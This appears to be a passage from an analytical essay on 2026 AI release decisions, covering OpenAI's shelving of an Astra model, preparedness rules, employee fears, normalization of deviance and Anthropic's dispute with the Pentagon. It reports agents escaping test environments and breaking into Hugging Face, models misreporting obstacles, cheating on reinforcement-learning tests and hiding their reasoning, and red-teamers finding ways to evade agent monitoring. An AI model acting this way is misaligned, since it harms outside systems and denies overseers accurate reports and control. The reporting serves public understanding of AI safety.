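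Like the X-47B, GPT-6.1 Astra could do its job, but its owner shelved it. A naval aviator might have feared that a good strike drone would end his career, but nobody at OpenAI stood to lose a career because Astra wrote good software. The objection to Astra also came from tests of the model itself, so the decision looks more like Army units leaving unreliable Shadow drones at home than like officers protecting their profession.

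The delay was short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the successor took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its task. OpenAI had reduced one of the two faults and seems to have accepted some of the other. Such release decisions are a matter of degree, and a company under pressure can lower its standards slightly each time.

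### Rules, law, money or culture

The slowdown in August followed a written rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before the company deploys it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. The rule leaves room for judgment, since a group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards and top management can accept or reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees the result.

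GPT-6.1 Astra fits the rule less well, because the framework's levels measure a model's capabilities and Astra failed on its behavior. The decision seems to have depended more on what Jain and her colleagues were willing to accept, which is closer to culture. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed turning such judgments into procedure by requiring a company to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of its most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards).

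The law explains the timing less well. OpenAI says its framework goes beyond what American and European rules currently require. Legal risk has grown since the decisions, though. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers tests inside a company. If they are right, the Act restrains release much more than internal use.

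Commercial interests favored both speed and caution. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. An agent that misreports what it has done is also a bad product. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan that September because demand for Astra was so high. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little immediate revenue by holding back its next model, so delay cost OpenAI less than usual.

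Siddiqui also links OpenAI's caution to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. Such pressure is the most plausible way staff culture could slow a release, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can move to a rival, so management has to care what they think. At a staff meeting that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. He evidently thought that how much a pause would hurt OpenAI depended on whether its rivals paused too.

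Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI. But while OpenAI was slowing down that August, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies had different models and had suffered different incidents, so the contrast does not show which culture is more cautious. It is a reason to doubt that a company's reputation for caution predicts what it will do with a particular model.

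### Employees who doubt their own models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

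The sources gave technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model finds more ways to cheat on them. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but the most advanced models increasingly hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

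Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, publicly agreed with him. Another researcher, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that concern rises with seniority.

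The two dozen anonymous sources are a small part of companies that employ thousands, and worried people are more likely to call a journalist. Their testimony still deserves more weight than pilots' doubts about drones, because the pilots were protecting their own positions, while these researchers owe their standing, and often much of their wealth, to the models they distrust. Frightening claims could also advertise how powerful a product is, though Coxon, who had given up his job, denied that this was a marketing stunt.

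Why do they keep building if so many of them are afraid? The researcher in Fortune blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon gave much the same reason, and did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes his fear that even a careful company would accept greater risks if the alternative was falling behind. The argument about competitors lets each company regard its own speed as a safety measure, because someone worse would otherwise lead. It may be true, but every company can make it, and it gives none of them a reason to stop first.

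Employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with the danger and might put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the start of training for one model to improve security. Its first point is a good answer to employees who would solve the problem by ending public releases, because internal agents caused the worst incidents of the year.

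### What the incidents changed

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from each other. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking skills. The company promised to secure its research environments, monitor more of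 its models' written reasoning and do more research on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two outside researchers tested the company's monitoring for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

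The brake therefore applied inside the company, but only after agents had attacked someone else's computers. Heath's and OpenAI's accounts suggest that the pause was partial and temporary, and Astra was on sale within weeks.

### Did warning signs become normal?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way organizations get used to danger. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights, and each time had studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe landing seemed to confirm this, so the standard for acceptable damage gradually loosened.

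Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules. The people involved did not think they were taking chances, because their group's sense of what was normal had shifted along with the evidence. Vaughan uses culture to explain why an organization moved too fast, while Builder uses it to explain why the Air Force moved too slowly.

Applying it to an AI company would require evidence that warning signs recurred without disaster and that a standard loosened in response. The first condition is probably met. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face. These smaller incidents had evidently not persuaded anyone to monitor the training runs.

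There is less evidence for the second condition, and much of it suggests the opposite. After July the companies treated the escapes as serious failures, disclosed them and stopped some work. OpenAI then tightened its standard enough to shelve a model for faults that the previous model had shown to a lesser degree. NASA's managers, by contrast, continued flights while they studied the seals. A company that had come to see such failures as normal would probably have explained the escapes away as quirks of testing.

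Anthropic's handling of its own early warning is a closer example. The company had set a threshold for the point at which AI speeds up research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as concluding from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

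When a threshold is this hard to measure, people who want to continue can honestly conclude each time that they have not reached it, which can lead to the kind of drift Vaughan described. But Anthropic gave METR access to private data, let it publish a review that disagreed with the company, and then declared the threshold met. A company that had grown used to the danger would be unlikely to do this. Because of Anthropic's redactions, others cannot judge how late the declaration came.

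Vaughan's idea also shares a weakness with the famous stories of military resistance. She began with a disaster and worked back to the warnings. Researchers don't study organizations this way when they accept small anomalies and never suffer for it, and a company that stopped work at every odd result from an AI model would never finish one. Internal records of which anomalies staff reported, and what their managers decided, would be better evidence than the number of incidents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades the companies from outside. Its summer 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C overall, and both a D+ for their plans against existential danger, eWeek reports. Those grades assess policies and disclosures, and are weak evidence of how staff treat a warning.

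### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI company's values can also limit what its customers do. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and refused restrictions. It cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger national security (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026).

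Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. This is a form of calibrated trust from a supplier well placed to know its models' faults. Anthropic objected to surveillance on principle, so better software would not remove that objection.

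The government had a serious case. Elected officials, unlike contractors, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. Congress and the courts already decide which uses are lawful, and the Pentagon has its own policy on human judgment over the use of force. A rifle maker does not choose the battles in which soldiers fire its rifles. The government's case is stronger for an AI model than for a rifle, because the supplier continues to train and update the model. Commanders who depend on it need to know that the company will not change the model's behaviour or withdraw it during an operation.

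On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood as of mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

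The majority's argument applies to any company that updates the models it sells, so it can't by itself explain why the government singled out Anthropic. The government's better answer is that only Anthropic had said in advance which lawful uses it would refuse. Critics can reply that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and that a designation designed for security threats also punishes the supplier.

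Hours after the label, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the deal's terms left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal therefore lost the company a customer and changed less about what the military could do. A single supplier's values can slow a military only if the other capable suppliers share them, or if its model is so much better that the military can't do without it. In the same months, the Pentagon was pressing its own services to use AI everywhere.
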